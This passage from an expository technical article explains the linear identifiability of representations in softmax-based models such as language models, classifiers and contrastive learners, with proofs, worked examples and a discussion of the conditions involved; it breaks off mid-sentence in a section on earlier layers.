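# Linear identifiability of representations learned by next-token prediction and contrastive training

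## What it means to identify a representation

A representation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an input in order to make a prediction. A family of networks is linearly identifiable if any two members that make the same predictions have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. This means a single matrix converts each of the first network's vectors into the second network's vector for the same input.

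Identifiability matters to people who study the internals of trained networks because many of their findings describe the geometry of representations. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's representations that separates English text from text in other languages. Suppose also that a second model, which started from different random weights, gives exactly the same probabilities for every next word. If the second model must also have such a direction, then the direction follows from the predictions. Otherwise, it may be an accident of one training run.

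Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, find it puzzling that so many models share certain linear patterns. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". The patterns are puzzling because models with different internal representations can produce identical predictions. How much these representations can differ depends on the last step of the computation, which turns the representation into a set of probabilities.

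### The form the models share

Take an input x and a set of possible outputs y. The embedding f(x) is the vector of d numbers that the model computes for x just before its final softmax layer. The unembedding g(y) is the vector of d numbers that the model assigns to the output y. Their inner product f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of matching entries, is the logit of y. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

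p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The denominator is the same for every y, so the formula is often shortened to "p(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y))". The function f can be arbitrarily complicated, with billions of weights. The only restriction is that f and g interact solely through an inner product, and everything that follows depends on this restriction.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(y | x) over the observed input-output pairs. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so two models that both reach this minimum make identical predictions. Marconato and colleagues list reasons why real training falls short of it. The dimension d is fixed in advance, which limits the distributions the model can express. A softmax also gives every string a positive probability, while many strings never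 occur in real text. Identical predictions are therefore an idealisation, but a useful starting point.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that many well-known systems fit the formula. In a language model, x is the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and y is the next token. The embedding is the network's last hidden vector at the final position, and the unembedding is the row of the output matrix for token y. Some models also add a bias to each logit. Appending a constant 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y) absorbs it, which adds one dimension to each vector. BERT, which fills in masked tokens instead of continuing a text, fits the formula in the same way.

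A classifier has the same form, except that y is a class label instead of a token. The function f is the whole network up to the layer before the logits, and g(y) is the weight vector of class y in the final layer.

Contrastive learners need slightly more care, because their set of candidate outputs changes from one example to the next. The standard case is InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for speech, images, text and reinforcement learning. The model receives an input x, for instance the first part of a recording, together with a set S of N candidates. One candidate, y⁺, really does follow x in the data. The other N − 1 are random distractors. The loss is the cross-entropy for picking out the true partner:

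loss = −E[ log ( exp(f(x)·g(y⁺)) / Σ_{y′ in S} exp(f(x)·g(y′)) ) ]

In the original notation the score is exp(zᵀWc), where c summarises the past, z encodes the candidate and W is a learned matrix. Setting f(x) = Wc and g(y) = z gives the shared form. Here g is a neural network because the candidates are stretches of sound or patches of an image, which are too numerous for a lookup table.

The logits of an InfoNCE learner and a language model estimate different quantities. Given x and the N candidates, the probability that candidate y_i is the true partner is proportional to p(y_i | x) times the product of p(y_l) over all the other candidates, because the others are random draws. Dividing by the product of p(y_l) over all N candidates leaves p(y_i | x) / p(y_i). At the optimum, the InfoNCE logit therefore equals the logarithm of this ratio plus a term that depends only on x, regardless of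 the number of distractors. A language model's logit equals log p(y | x) plus a term that also depends only on x.

According to Roeder and colleagues, the family does not include Word2Vec, an influential 2013 method for learning word vectors, because Word2Vec applies a further nonlinearity to the score.

### Equal distributions, equivalent models

Identifiability is an old term from statistics. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if any two parameter values that give the same distribution over observations are equal. They illustrate this with a coin. If it lands heads with probability θ, enough tosses reveal θ, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads when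 the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no amount of data can distinguish the settings (1, 1) and (2, 2).

In the second case, however, the tosses do fix the ratio, so they determine μ and σ up to a common scaling. Neural networks require this weaker notion of identifiability. We first define which models count as equivalent, then call a model family identifiable up to that equivalence if models with equal distributions are always equivalent. The narrower the equivalence, the stronger the result. If all models with the same predictions counted as equivalent, the result would be trivially true and useless. Hyvärinen and colleagues also stress that identifiability is a property of the model family, not of the method used to fit it, so a better optimiser cannot recover what the distribution does not determine.

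The weights of a neural network cannot be identified in the strict sense. The simplest reason, given by Roeder and colleagues, is that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be reordered in 1,000! ways, all of which give the same predictions.

The swap does not touch the functions f and g, though, and this is why the theory moves from weights to functions. Two kinds of freedom remain even there. Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding raises all the logits for a given x by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it. Predictions therefore depend only on the unembedding differences g(y) − g(y0), where y0 is some reference output chosen once and for all. The second freedom is larger. Choose any invertible d-by-d matrix A, replace f by Af, and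 multiply the unembedding differences by the inverse transpose of A. Every inner product keeps its value:

(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀ(g(y) − g(y0))) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0))

For example, doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding difference changes lengths and angles but leaves every prediction the same.

This second freedom is the linear ambiguity, and the predictions cannot remove it. Roeder and colleagues prove that it is the only freedom left in the embeddings and the unembedding differences when both are varied enough to span all d dimensions. The representation is then identifiable up to a linear map.

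### Agreement between models and agreement with the world

"Identifiable" has had two meanings in this literature, and a researcher working with a concept direction needs to know which one a theorem uses. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) named and defined the two separately in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*.

Identifiability is defined relative to a group of permitted maps, such as the invertible linear maps. A representation is statistically identifiable if, for any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, some permitted map carries one setting's representation onto the other's. Training runs that reach the minimum then agree up to a permitted map. Structural identifiability assumes that the data arose from latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as the position of an object in a picture or the topic of a text. It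 requires that, for every setting that minimises the loss, some permitted map carries the learned representation onto those variables. Both definitions allow an error of size ε, and identifiability is exact when ε = 0. Nelson and colleagues informally describe the first kind as making representations consistent and the second as making them consistently "correct".

If two runs both match the latent variables up to a linear map, they match each other up to a linear map, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The converse is false. For example, if analysts use least squares to fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, they all get the same slope given unlimited data. The slope is therefore statistically identifiable, even though the line doesn't recover the curve.

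Statistical and structural results also need different assumptions. Statistical results for softmax models can rest on the form of the model and on how varied its embeddings are, and a researcher can at least inspect both. Structural results need assumptions about how the data arose, which are much harder to check because the latent variables are by definition unobserved. Nelson and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known theorem about contrastive learning, arguing that nobody can validate its condition on the latent space without already having the true factors. Structural theorems still have value, but their conclusions are only as credible as their assumptions about how the data arose.

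In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) had already noted that the theorem of Roeder, Metz and Kingma relates learned representations to each other, not to the truth. A statistical identifiability theorem can support the researcher's inference from the English direction in one model to one in its twin, but it gives no reason to think that the direction tracks a variable called "language" that helped to produce the text.

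### Where the question came from

The double meaning comes partly from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering separate sources from mixtures of them. Linear ICA assumes that the observed signals are x = Ms, where s is a vector of statistically independent sources and M is an unknown invertible matrix. Identifiability proofs for this model usually assume that the data came from such a mixture, which makes the two notions hard to tell apart.

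Whether s can be recovered depends on the shape of its distribution. If the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the sources and undoing the rotation in M leaves the distribution of x unchanged. Statisticians have known this for decades as the "factor rotation" problem in factor analysis. Non-Gaussian sources lack this symmetry. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the central limit theorem to explain how such sources can be recovered. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the combinations of the observed signals that look least Gaussian are the original sources. The data then determine the sources up to their order, sign and scale.

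The result no longer holds if the matrix M is replaced with an arbitrary smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) summarise the reason in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, drawing on a 1999 proof by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. For any two variables x1 and x2, one can build a function of the pair that is independent of x1. One example is the percentile of x2 among all cases with the same x1, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever x1 is. So x1 and this percentile are a pair of independent components that accounts for the data perfectly. Starting from x2 instead gives a different pair, so if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could be taken for a source. Requiring the components to be non-Gaussian doesn't help, since a nonlinear transformation can give a single component any distribution. There are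 infinitely many solutions, and *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) adds the more serious problem that they have no trivial relation to one another.

Extra information can make the sources identifiable. Suppose that each observation x comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of the observation, the recent past of the series, or a class label. Suppose also that the sources depend on u but are independent of one another given u. The distributions of the sources shift as u changes, so a false decomposition that works at one value of u will generally fail at others. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that the sources are identifiable if u affects them strongly and in sufficiently varied ways. Each source can then be recovered up to an invertible transformation of its own, although for some simple families of distributions a linear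 mixing remains to be undone. Their estimation method, generalized contrastive learning, trains a network to distinguish true pairs of x and u from shuffled ones.

That is already close to the models of the shared softmax form. A classifier has labels, and a next-token predictor has a past and a future, which can serve as x and u. Roeder and colleagues built on these proofs and kept their requirement of variety, but dropped the explicit model of how the data arose. Their result covers GPT-2, but it establishes only agreement between models.

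### The linear representation hypothesis

The researcher's opening question assumed that a concept can correspond to a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode human-interpretable concepts as directions or subspaces of their activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and count 447 papers from 2025 alone that use the phrase. They distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so permissive that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis. Both versions describe how a single network encodes concepts,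 whereas linear identifiability relates two networks and does not require either to encode anything along a straight line. For example, two models could agree up to a linear map even if one arranges the days of the week in a circle and the other in an ellipse.

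## Proving that equal predictions give linearly related representations

Any invertible matrix A turns a softmax model into another model with the same predictions. It is less obvious that such a matrix must connect any two models that make the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues proved this in a 2020 preprint, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. The proof uses only logarithms and matrix inversion, so it is easy to see which step needs which condition.

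Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give the theorem in its current form. Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with the same outputs and the same number of dimensions d. Suppose that the first model meets the diversity condition: its embeddings span all d dimensions, and so do its unembedding differences. (A set of vectors spans d dimensions if it contains d vectors none of which is a weighted sum of the others.) If the two models give every output the same probability for every input, then there is one invertible matrix A such that, for all x and y,

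f′(x) = A f(x)

g′(y) − g′(y0) = A⁻ᵀ (g(y) − g(y0))

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Nielsen and colleagues state the theorem as an "if and only if", because two models that satisfy these equations have the same logits up to a term that the softmax cancels.

### The embeddings

Fix an input x and compare the probabilities that the first model gives to two outputs, y1 and y0:

p(y1 | x) / p(y0 | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y1)) / exp(f(x)·g(y0))

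Both probabilities have the same denominator, the sum over all outputs, so it cancels. This matters because the denominator is the only part of the softmax that mixes the outputs together. Taking logarithms leaves an inner product:

log [ p(y1 | x) / p(y0 | x) ] = f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0))

The second model makes the same predictions, so its log ratio is the same number:

f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y1) − g′(y0))

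A single equation of this kind says little about f′(x), which has d entries. But the diversity condition guarantees that there are d outputs, y1 to yd, whose differences from y0 are linearly independent. Each of them supplies an equation. Let L be the d-by-d matrix whose columns are the first model's differences g(yi) − g(y0), and let L′ be the matching matrix for the second model. The d equations then become

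Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

Both sides are the same list of d log ratios, which each model computes from its own vectors. The columns of L are linearly independent, so L has an inverse, and

f(x) = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ f′(x)

The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ does not depend on x, so the same matrix maps f′(x) to f(x) for every input, however complicated the two networks are. All the nonlinearity is in f and f′, and the final layer acts linearly on their outputs.

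We still need to show that this matrix is invertible. If it weren't, it would map every f′(x) into a space of fewer than d dimensions, and the first model's embeddings would all lie in that space. The diversity condition rules this out, so the matrix has an inverse, A = L′⁻ᵀLᵀ, and f′(x) = A f(x).

The proof assumes diversity only for the first model, and the second model's diversity follows. Roeder and colleagues had assumed that both L and L′ are invertible. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove the version that needs only one diverse model in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. A researcher who has only one network can therefore check the condition there and apply the result to every model of the same dimension that makes the same predictions.

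A different choice of y0 or of the other d outputs changes L and L′ but not A, because the embeddings span the whole space and a matrix is determined by what it does to d linearly independent vectors.

For a contrastive learner, the denominator still cancels as long as both outputs belong to the candidate set S. Roeder and colleagues therefore build L from d pairs of outputs, without a common reference. Each pair can come from a different candidate set, so S can be much smaller than d. The same pairs must be available for every input, or A could change with x. InfoNCE meets this requirement with at least two distractors, because it draws them at random from the whole dataset, so any two outputs can appear in the same candidate set.

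### The unembeddings

The same method works for the unembeddings, with inputs and outputs trading places. Choose d inputs, x1 to xd, whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent, and make these embeddings the columns of a matrix N. The second model's embeddings of the same inputs are then the columns of AN. For any output y, write Δ(y) for g(y) − g(y0) and Δ′(y) for g′(y) − g′(y0). The equality of log ratios holds at each of the d inputs, and stacking the equations gives

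Nᵀ Δ(y) = (AN)ᵀ Δ′(y) = Nᵀ Aᵀ Δ′(y)

Since N is invertible, Nᵀ drops out from both sides. This leaves Δ(y) = AᵀΔ′(y), or Δ′(y) = A⁻ᵀΔ(y), which completes the proof.

Roeder and colleagues defined linear identifiability with two invertible matrices, A for the embeddings and B for the unembeddings, but did not say how they were related. The modern form adds that A determines B. For example, the smallest GPT-2 model has d = 768. If another model of that dimension makes exactly the same predictions, the 589,824 entries of A and one vector added to all the unembeddings fully describe how the two models' representations differ, no matter how many texts one compares.

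Because the softmax cancels this shift, the theorem covers only differences of unembeddings. Nielsen and colleagues (in the 2025 paper) show how the shift appears in the algebra if one works with g(y) itself. They compare one output's log probability at two different inputs. The softmax denominator depends on the input, so this time it doesn't cancel, and it leaves a constant behind. The result is

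g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y) + b

where b is the same vector for every output. Subtracting the equation for y0 removes b.

The original theorem wrongly gives g′(y) = B g(y), without the added vector b. In the appendix, Roeder and colleagues attach an extra entry of 1 to each unembedding and later delete the matrix column that multiplies it, which removes b. The mistake does not affect the result for embeddings. But anyone who compares the output matrices of two models should first subtract a reference row from every row in each matrix, or centre the rows on zero as Nielsen and colleagues do in the 2026 paper.

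### A worked example in two dimensions

Let d = 2, and suppose three outputs have unembeddings g(y0) = (0, 0), g(y1) = (1, 0) and g(y2) = (0, 1), and an input x has embedding f(x) = (2, 1). Let A be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Its inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ, has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). We build a second model by multiplying the embedding by A and the unembeddings by A⁻ᵀ, which gives the values in the right-hand column.

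| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of x | (2, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Unembedding of y0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unembedding of y1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Unembedding of y2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Logits of y0, y1, y2 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |

For instance, the second model's logit for y1 is 5 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2, the same as in the first. The two models make the same predictions even though their vectors are quite different and the unembeddings of y1 and y2 are no longer perpendicular in the second.

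Now suppose that a researcher receives the two models without being told A. Write (a, b) for the first model's embedding of any input and (a′, b′) for the second's. The log ratio of y1 to y0 is a in the first model and 0.5a′ − 0.5b′ in the second. The log ratio of y2 to y0 is b in the first and b′ in the second. Since the models agree,

a = 0.5a′ − 0.5b′

b = b′

Solving for the second model's entries gives a′ = 2a + b and b′ = b. These coefficients form the rows of A, (2, 1) and (0, 1). In the notation of the proof, L is the identity matrix, L′ has columns (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1), and L′⁻ᵀLᵀ equals A.

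The embeddings of x alone would not have been enough to determine the matrix, because the matrix with rows (2.5, 0) and (0, 1) also sends (2, 1) to (5, 1). That matrix fails on other inputs, such as one whose embedding in the first model is (0, 3), with logits 0, 0 and 3. The correct matrix sends (0, 3) to (3, 3), which gives the same logits in the second model. The other matrix leaves (0, 3) unchanged, which gives y1 a logit of −1.5 instead of 0.

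The example also shows why the original claim about g fails. Adding (10, 10) to all three unembeddings in the second model changes the logits for x to 60, 62 and 61 but leaves the probabilities the same. Then g(y0) = (0, 0) and g′(y0) = (10, 10), and no matrix maps the zero vector to a nonzero one. The differences between unembeddings are unchanged, so they still give the right A.

### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves out

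The proof requires the two models' probabilities to be exactly equal, which is almost never true of independently trained models, as Nielsen and colleagues note in the 2026 paper. But the proof works one input at a time. Suppose that two language models agree exactly on all English text but not on French, and that the first model's embeddings of English text span all d dimensions. Then a single matrix maps one model's embeddings of English text to the other's, but the theorem doesn't determine how their embeddings of French are related.

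Marconato and colleagues treat f and g as non-parametric, meaning they can be any functions. The two models can have different architectures and numbers of layers, provided they share d and the set of outputs. The conclusion also holds for a restricted family of networks, because the proof doesn't depend on how a network computes f. Restricting the family can only shrink the set of possible matrices A. For example, if the architecture forces every entry of the embedding to be nonnegative, then a matrix that would make some entries negative cannot relate two models in the family.

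The theorem doesn't involve latent variables, meaning or human concepts. The proof uses outputs only as labels, so it would still hold if every token were replaced with an arbitrary code number. Marconato and colleagues make a similar point about parallel differences between word vectors. In principle, the difference between the vectors for two strings of random characters could be parallel to the difference between the vectors for two others.

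The researcher's direction for English shows the consequence. Write it as a vector w, so that the score w·f(x) is high for English text and low for other text. In the second model, the vector A⁻ᵀw gives exactly the same scores:

(A⁻ᵀw)·f′(x) = (A⁻ᵀw)·(A f(x)) = w·f(x)

But the calculation works for any w, even one chosen at random, so a direction can reappear in the second model without meaning anything. Roeder and colleagues raise a related worry about social bias. If a model learns a biased representation, identifiability makes the bias reproducible, and people may mistake reproducibility for objectivity.

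### The parallel result for energy-based models

A few months before the preprint of Roeder and colleagues, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a similar theorem for conditional energy-based models. Such a model assigns a number called the energy to each possible x, given some y, and treats low-energy values of x as likely. Here the energy is an inner product of two learned feature vectors:

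p(x | y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y)

The formula resembles the softmax, but a classifier predicts the label y from an image x, whereas the energy-based model gives a probability distribution over images for a given label. Its normaliser Z(y) is therefore an integral over all possible x and depends on y.

The proof again takes logarithms, compares d + 1 values of y at the same x, and inverts a matrix of differences in g. The normalisers do not cancel here, because each value of y has its own. They leave a constant vector c, giving f′(x) = A f(x) + c. Adding a fixed vector to every f(x) does not change the predictions, because it multiplies exp(−f(x)·g(y)) by a factor that depends only on y, which Z(y) cancels. In a softmax model, a fixed vector can instead be added to every unembedding without changing the predictions.

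Khemakhem and colleagues also use different conditions. Like Roeder and colleagues, they need d linearly independent differences in g, but to make A invertible they require f to be differentiable and its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, to have full rank. Derivatives with respect to x make sense for images but not for strings of tokens, so this version does not apply to language models. In an appendix, they show that d linearly independent differences between values of f also make A invertible, without requiring derivatives. They also describe a network that meets their conditions, with leaky ReLU activations (which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero), full-rank weight matrices, and layer widths that either never increase or never decrease.

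The energy-based theorem covers models with more features than input variables. Khemakhem and colleagues believe no earlier result for nonlinear models did. They need this case because of a second theorem in the paper, which shows that their models can approximate any conditional density that is positive on a compact (closed and bounded) domain if d is large enough. The required d may exceed the number of input variables.

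Khemakhem and colleagues reduce the linear ambiguity that remains in Roeder and colleagues' result. If the features can take every non-negative value but no negative ones, then two equivalent models have the same features up to reordering, rescaling and a constant. Intuitively, this is because almost any rotation would give some non-negative vectors negative entries. They reach the same conclusion without the sign restriction by adding the square of each feature to the model, which doubles the number of features and requires correspondingly more variety in g. Both results require at least as many input variables as features.

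Whether the stronger result is worth these restrictions depends on how the representations will be used. Khemakhem and colleagues argue that a linear map may be harmless if the features are next used to train a classifier, because a flat boundary between classes stays flat. As a counterexample, they give a causal discovery method that tests whether individual recovered variables are statistically independent of the observations. Mixing the variables, even by a rotation, would make those tests useless.

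## Checking the conditions: span, dimension, vocabulary and layer

Anyone who has the network can check the diversity condition, because it concerns vectors that the network stores or computes. It is harder to check whether two models share a vocabulary in the relevant sense, or whether the theorem extends to the layer in which a researcher found a direction.

### Enough outputs, pointing in enough directions

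A model with K outputs has K − 1 unembedding differences, because one output serves as the reference. Spanning d dimensions takes at least d differences, so the model needs at least d + 1 outputs. (An appendix by Nelson and colleagues puts the minimum at d, which is one too few.) Biases add a dimension, which raises the minimum to d + 2.

Language models meet this requirement easily. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues also argue that if d + 1 unembeddings are drawn at random, their differences are linearly dependent with probability zero, just as three random points in the plane almost never lie on one line. Since networks start from random weights, they consider the condition mild. But the argument rules out only exact dependence, and training could still push the unembeddings very close to a lower-dimensional space.

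Classifiers often fail to meet the condition. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 512 dimensions. With ten classes, the network has nine unembedding differences, so at least 503 dimensions have no effect on its predictions. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it has 999 differences and can meet the condition. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions in its last hidden layer, so it fails even on ImageNet.

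Having enough outputs doesn't guarantee that their differences span the space. One can check this by subtracting the row for y0 from every other row of the output matrix and computing the singular values of the result. The singular values measure how far the differences extend in each of d perpendicular directions, and the condition requires all d values to be positive. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the covariance matrix of the unembeddings having no zero eigenvalue.

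The embeddings need the same check on at least d inputs. If they fail, more data may not help, because many language models apply layer normalisation just before the final layer. This normalisation subtracts from each vector the mean of its entries. Unless the network then adds a learned offset, all the embeddings lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions, whatever the inputs.

In trained networks, very small singular values are a more likely problem than exact zeros. The proof recovers an embedding from log ratios by inverting the matrix L of unembedding differences, which magnifies errors in directions where the differences hardly vary. For example, suppose the differences are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and the embedding is (a, b), so the log ratios are a and a + 0.01b. The differences are linearly independent, so the theorem holds. But if a second model's log ratios are a and a + 0.01b + 0.01, inverting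 the same L gives (a, b + 1) instead of (a, b). In general, an error of size δ in the log ratios can move the embedding by as much as δ divided by the smallest singular value of L. It helps to choose outputs whose differences point in well-separated directions, or to use the whole vocabulary and solve by least squares. If some singular values remain tiny, small errors in the log ratios can still cause large errors in the corresponding directions, even though the theorem holds.

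### Dimensions that do not affect predictions

Marconato and colleagues worked out which parts of the theorem still hold when the diversity condition fails. Let F be the span of the embeddings and G the span of the unembedding differences. Predictions depend only on inner products between vectors in F and vectors in G, so any part of an embedding perpendicular to all of G has no effect on them, and neither does any part of an unembedding difference perpendicular to all of F.

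Let P_F and P_G be the orthogonal projections onto the two spaces, the matrices that replace a vector with the nearest point in F or G. Write Δ(y) for g(y) − g(y0), as before. Since f(x) already lies in F and Δ(y) already lies in G,

f(x)·Δ(y) = f(x)·(P_F P_G Δ(y))

Projecting all of G onto F gives a subspace M, and projecting all of F onto G gives a subspace N. Marconato and colleagues prove that only the parts of the vectors in these subspaces matter:

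f(x)·Δ(y) = (P_M f(x))·(P_N Δ(y))

M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the dimension of F minus the dimension of the part of F perpendicular to G. The effective complexity is d if the model meets the diversity condition and less than d otherwise.

For example, let F contain all vectors of the form (a, b, 0) and G all vectors of the form (a, 0, c). Then P_F sets the third coordinate to zero and P_G sets the second to zero. Their product keeps only the first coordinate, so M and N are both the first axis and the effective complexity is 1. (The paper uses this example but misprints P_G as the projection onto the second and third axes.)

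M and N can also differ from each other and from the overlap of F and G. Suppose all the embeddings in two dimensions are multiples of (1, 0) and all the unembedding differences are multiples of (1, 1). These two lines meet only at zero, but they are not perpendicular, so projecting either line onto the other gives all of the other line. M is the first line, N is the second, and the effective complexity is again 1.

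The predictions alone determine the effective complexity. It is the rank, or number of linearly independent rows, of a table with one row for each input and one column for each output, where each entry is the log ratio of that output's probability to y0's, given that input. Two models with the same predictions therefore have the same effective complexity, even if they have different numbers of dimensions.

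### Extended linear equivalence

Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), which may differ in dimension. Marconato and colleagues call them extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices A and B such that, for all x and y,

P_M′ f′(x) = A P_M f(x)

P_N′ Δ′(y) = B P_N Δ(y)

AᵀB = P_M P_N

A must map M invertibly onto M′, and B must map N invertibly onto N′. The third equation keeps the inner products equal. If both models have the same dimension and meet the diversity condition, all the projections are identity matrices, and the third equation reduces to B = A⁻ᵀ, as in the original theorem.

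Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. They assume nothing about span or dimension, but their result does not constrain the representations outside M and N.

For example, a three-dimensional model might have four outputs with unembeddings g(y0) = (0, 0, 5), g(y1) = (1, 0, 5), g(y2) = (0, 1, 5) and g(y3) = (1, 1, 5). The differences from g(y0) are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which span only a plane, although four outputs could be enough for three dimensions. An input with embedding (a, b, c) has logits 5c, a + 5c, b + 5c and a + b + 5c. The softmax cancels the shared 5c, so c can take any value without changing the probabilities.

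Suppose that the embeddings themselves span all three dimensions. Then M and N are both the plane of the first two coordinates, and the effective complexity is 2. The models in this table all make the same predictions:

| | Original model | Bent model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of x | (a, b, c) | (a, b, c²) | (a, b) |
| Unembedding of y0 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Unembedding of y1 | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
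| Unembedding of y2 | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding of y3 | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 1) |

No matrix turns the original embeddings into the bent ones. If two inputs have original embeddings (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2), their bent embeddings are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 4), but a linear map that sends the first to (0, 0, 1) must send the second to (0, 0, 2). Squaring also loses information, because it maps c = 1 and c = −1 to the same value. The third coordinate could just as well be random noise, or a perfect record of whether the text is in English.

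A researcher who finds an English direction w should therefore check whether it lies in M. If w is (0, 0, 1) in the original model, it may separate English from other text perfectly and still have no counterpart in a second model with the same predictions. In the ten-class ResNet-18, M has at most nine dimensions, so a probe that uses all 512 numbers can easily pick up information that the predictions do not determine. Marconato and colleagues use the same subspaces to establish which linear properties all equivalent models share.

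The theorem cannot relate two models of different dimension if both meet the diversity condition. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and the largest has 1,600. If both meet the condition, these are also their effective complexities, so the two models cannot make the same predictions on every input. They could do so only if at least 832 of the larger model's dimensions were unused.

Some indirect evidence suggests that trained language models have only small distortions outside M and N. Researchers often plot embeddings and unembeddings along the few directions in which they vary most, and these plots show parallel patterns. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions outside M and N would dominate such plots and hide the patterns. They suggest that the models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm makes small distortions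 more likely.

### Different vocabularies and impossible tokens

Both theorems require the two models to have the same outputs, but language models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. Marconato and colleagues hypothesise, but do not prove, that an equivalence might still hold for the tokens two vocabularies share, under suitable conditions on the probabilities.

The original proof uses only log ratios, so it would still work for two models with different vocabularies if they agreed on every ratio between shared tokens and the differences between those tokens' unembeddings spanned the space. But there is little reason to expect such agreement. Suppose that both vocabularies contain "un" and "happy", but only the second contains "unhappy". The second model uses "un" for fewer words, so it should give "un" a lower probability, even if the two models assign the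 same probability to every complete text.

Impossible tokens are a problem even for two runs of the same model. If a token's true probability is zero, no finite logit can match it, so the cross-entropy has no minimum, only a lower limit that training keeps approaching. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, calculate how fast training approaches this limit in a simplified model of the final layer. They consider a single context in which m of the V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely and the rest are impossible. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the gap between the logits of possible and impossible tokens grows for ever. After a long training time t, the cross-entropy exceeds its lower limit by about m(V − m)/(Vt). Doubling the training time halves this excess and adds only about 0.7 to the gap.

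Two runs that stop at different times can therefore give almost identical probabilities but noticeably different log ratios, and the proof compares log ratios. For example, if one run gives an impossible token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other gives it 10⁻¹⁰, the log ratios differ by about 2.3. If no parameter setting minimises the expected loss, statistical identifiability is trivially true and implies nothing about actual runs.

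Whether next-token probabilities in real text are ever exactly zero is debatable. Nelson and colleagues need every token to have a positive probability after almost every input, and consider this trivially true if any token might come next. Typing errors and quotations make almost any continuation possible in human writing. Marconato and colleagues, however, expect that some sequences never occur in text on the internet. A training set also contains only one continuation for most long contexts, so a model that fits it closely approaches a distribution with many zeros.

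The fixed dimension d is a separate limit. Zucchet and colleagues show that, even with ideal embeddings, a softmax model needs d to be at least 2m to represent every possible set of m equally likely tokens. With d = 768, m can be at most 384.

Two models that cannot match the true distribution might still make the same predictions if there is only one best approximation. Nelson and colleagues argue that there is only one, but they assume the unembeddings are fixed. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, so two optimal runs could have the same loss but different predictions.

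### Earlier layers

The theorems above apply to the last hidden vector, f(x), while interpretability researchers mostly study earlier layers. Let h(x) be the vector at an earlier layer and r the function that the remaining layers compute, so that f(x) = r(h(x)). If we apply any invertible function to h(x), however nonlinear, and the later layers undo it before applying r, then f(x) and the predictions stay the same. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the geometry of h from the predictions unless we restrict the later layers.

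Nelson and colleagues restrict how much the later layers can distort distances. They assume that any two hidden vectors u and v that are close together satisfy

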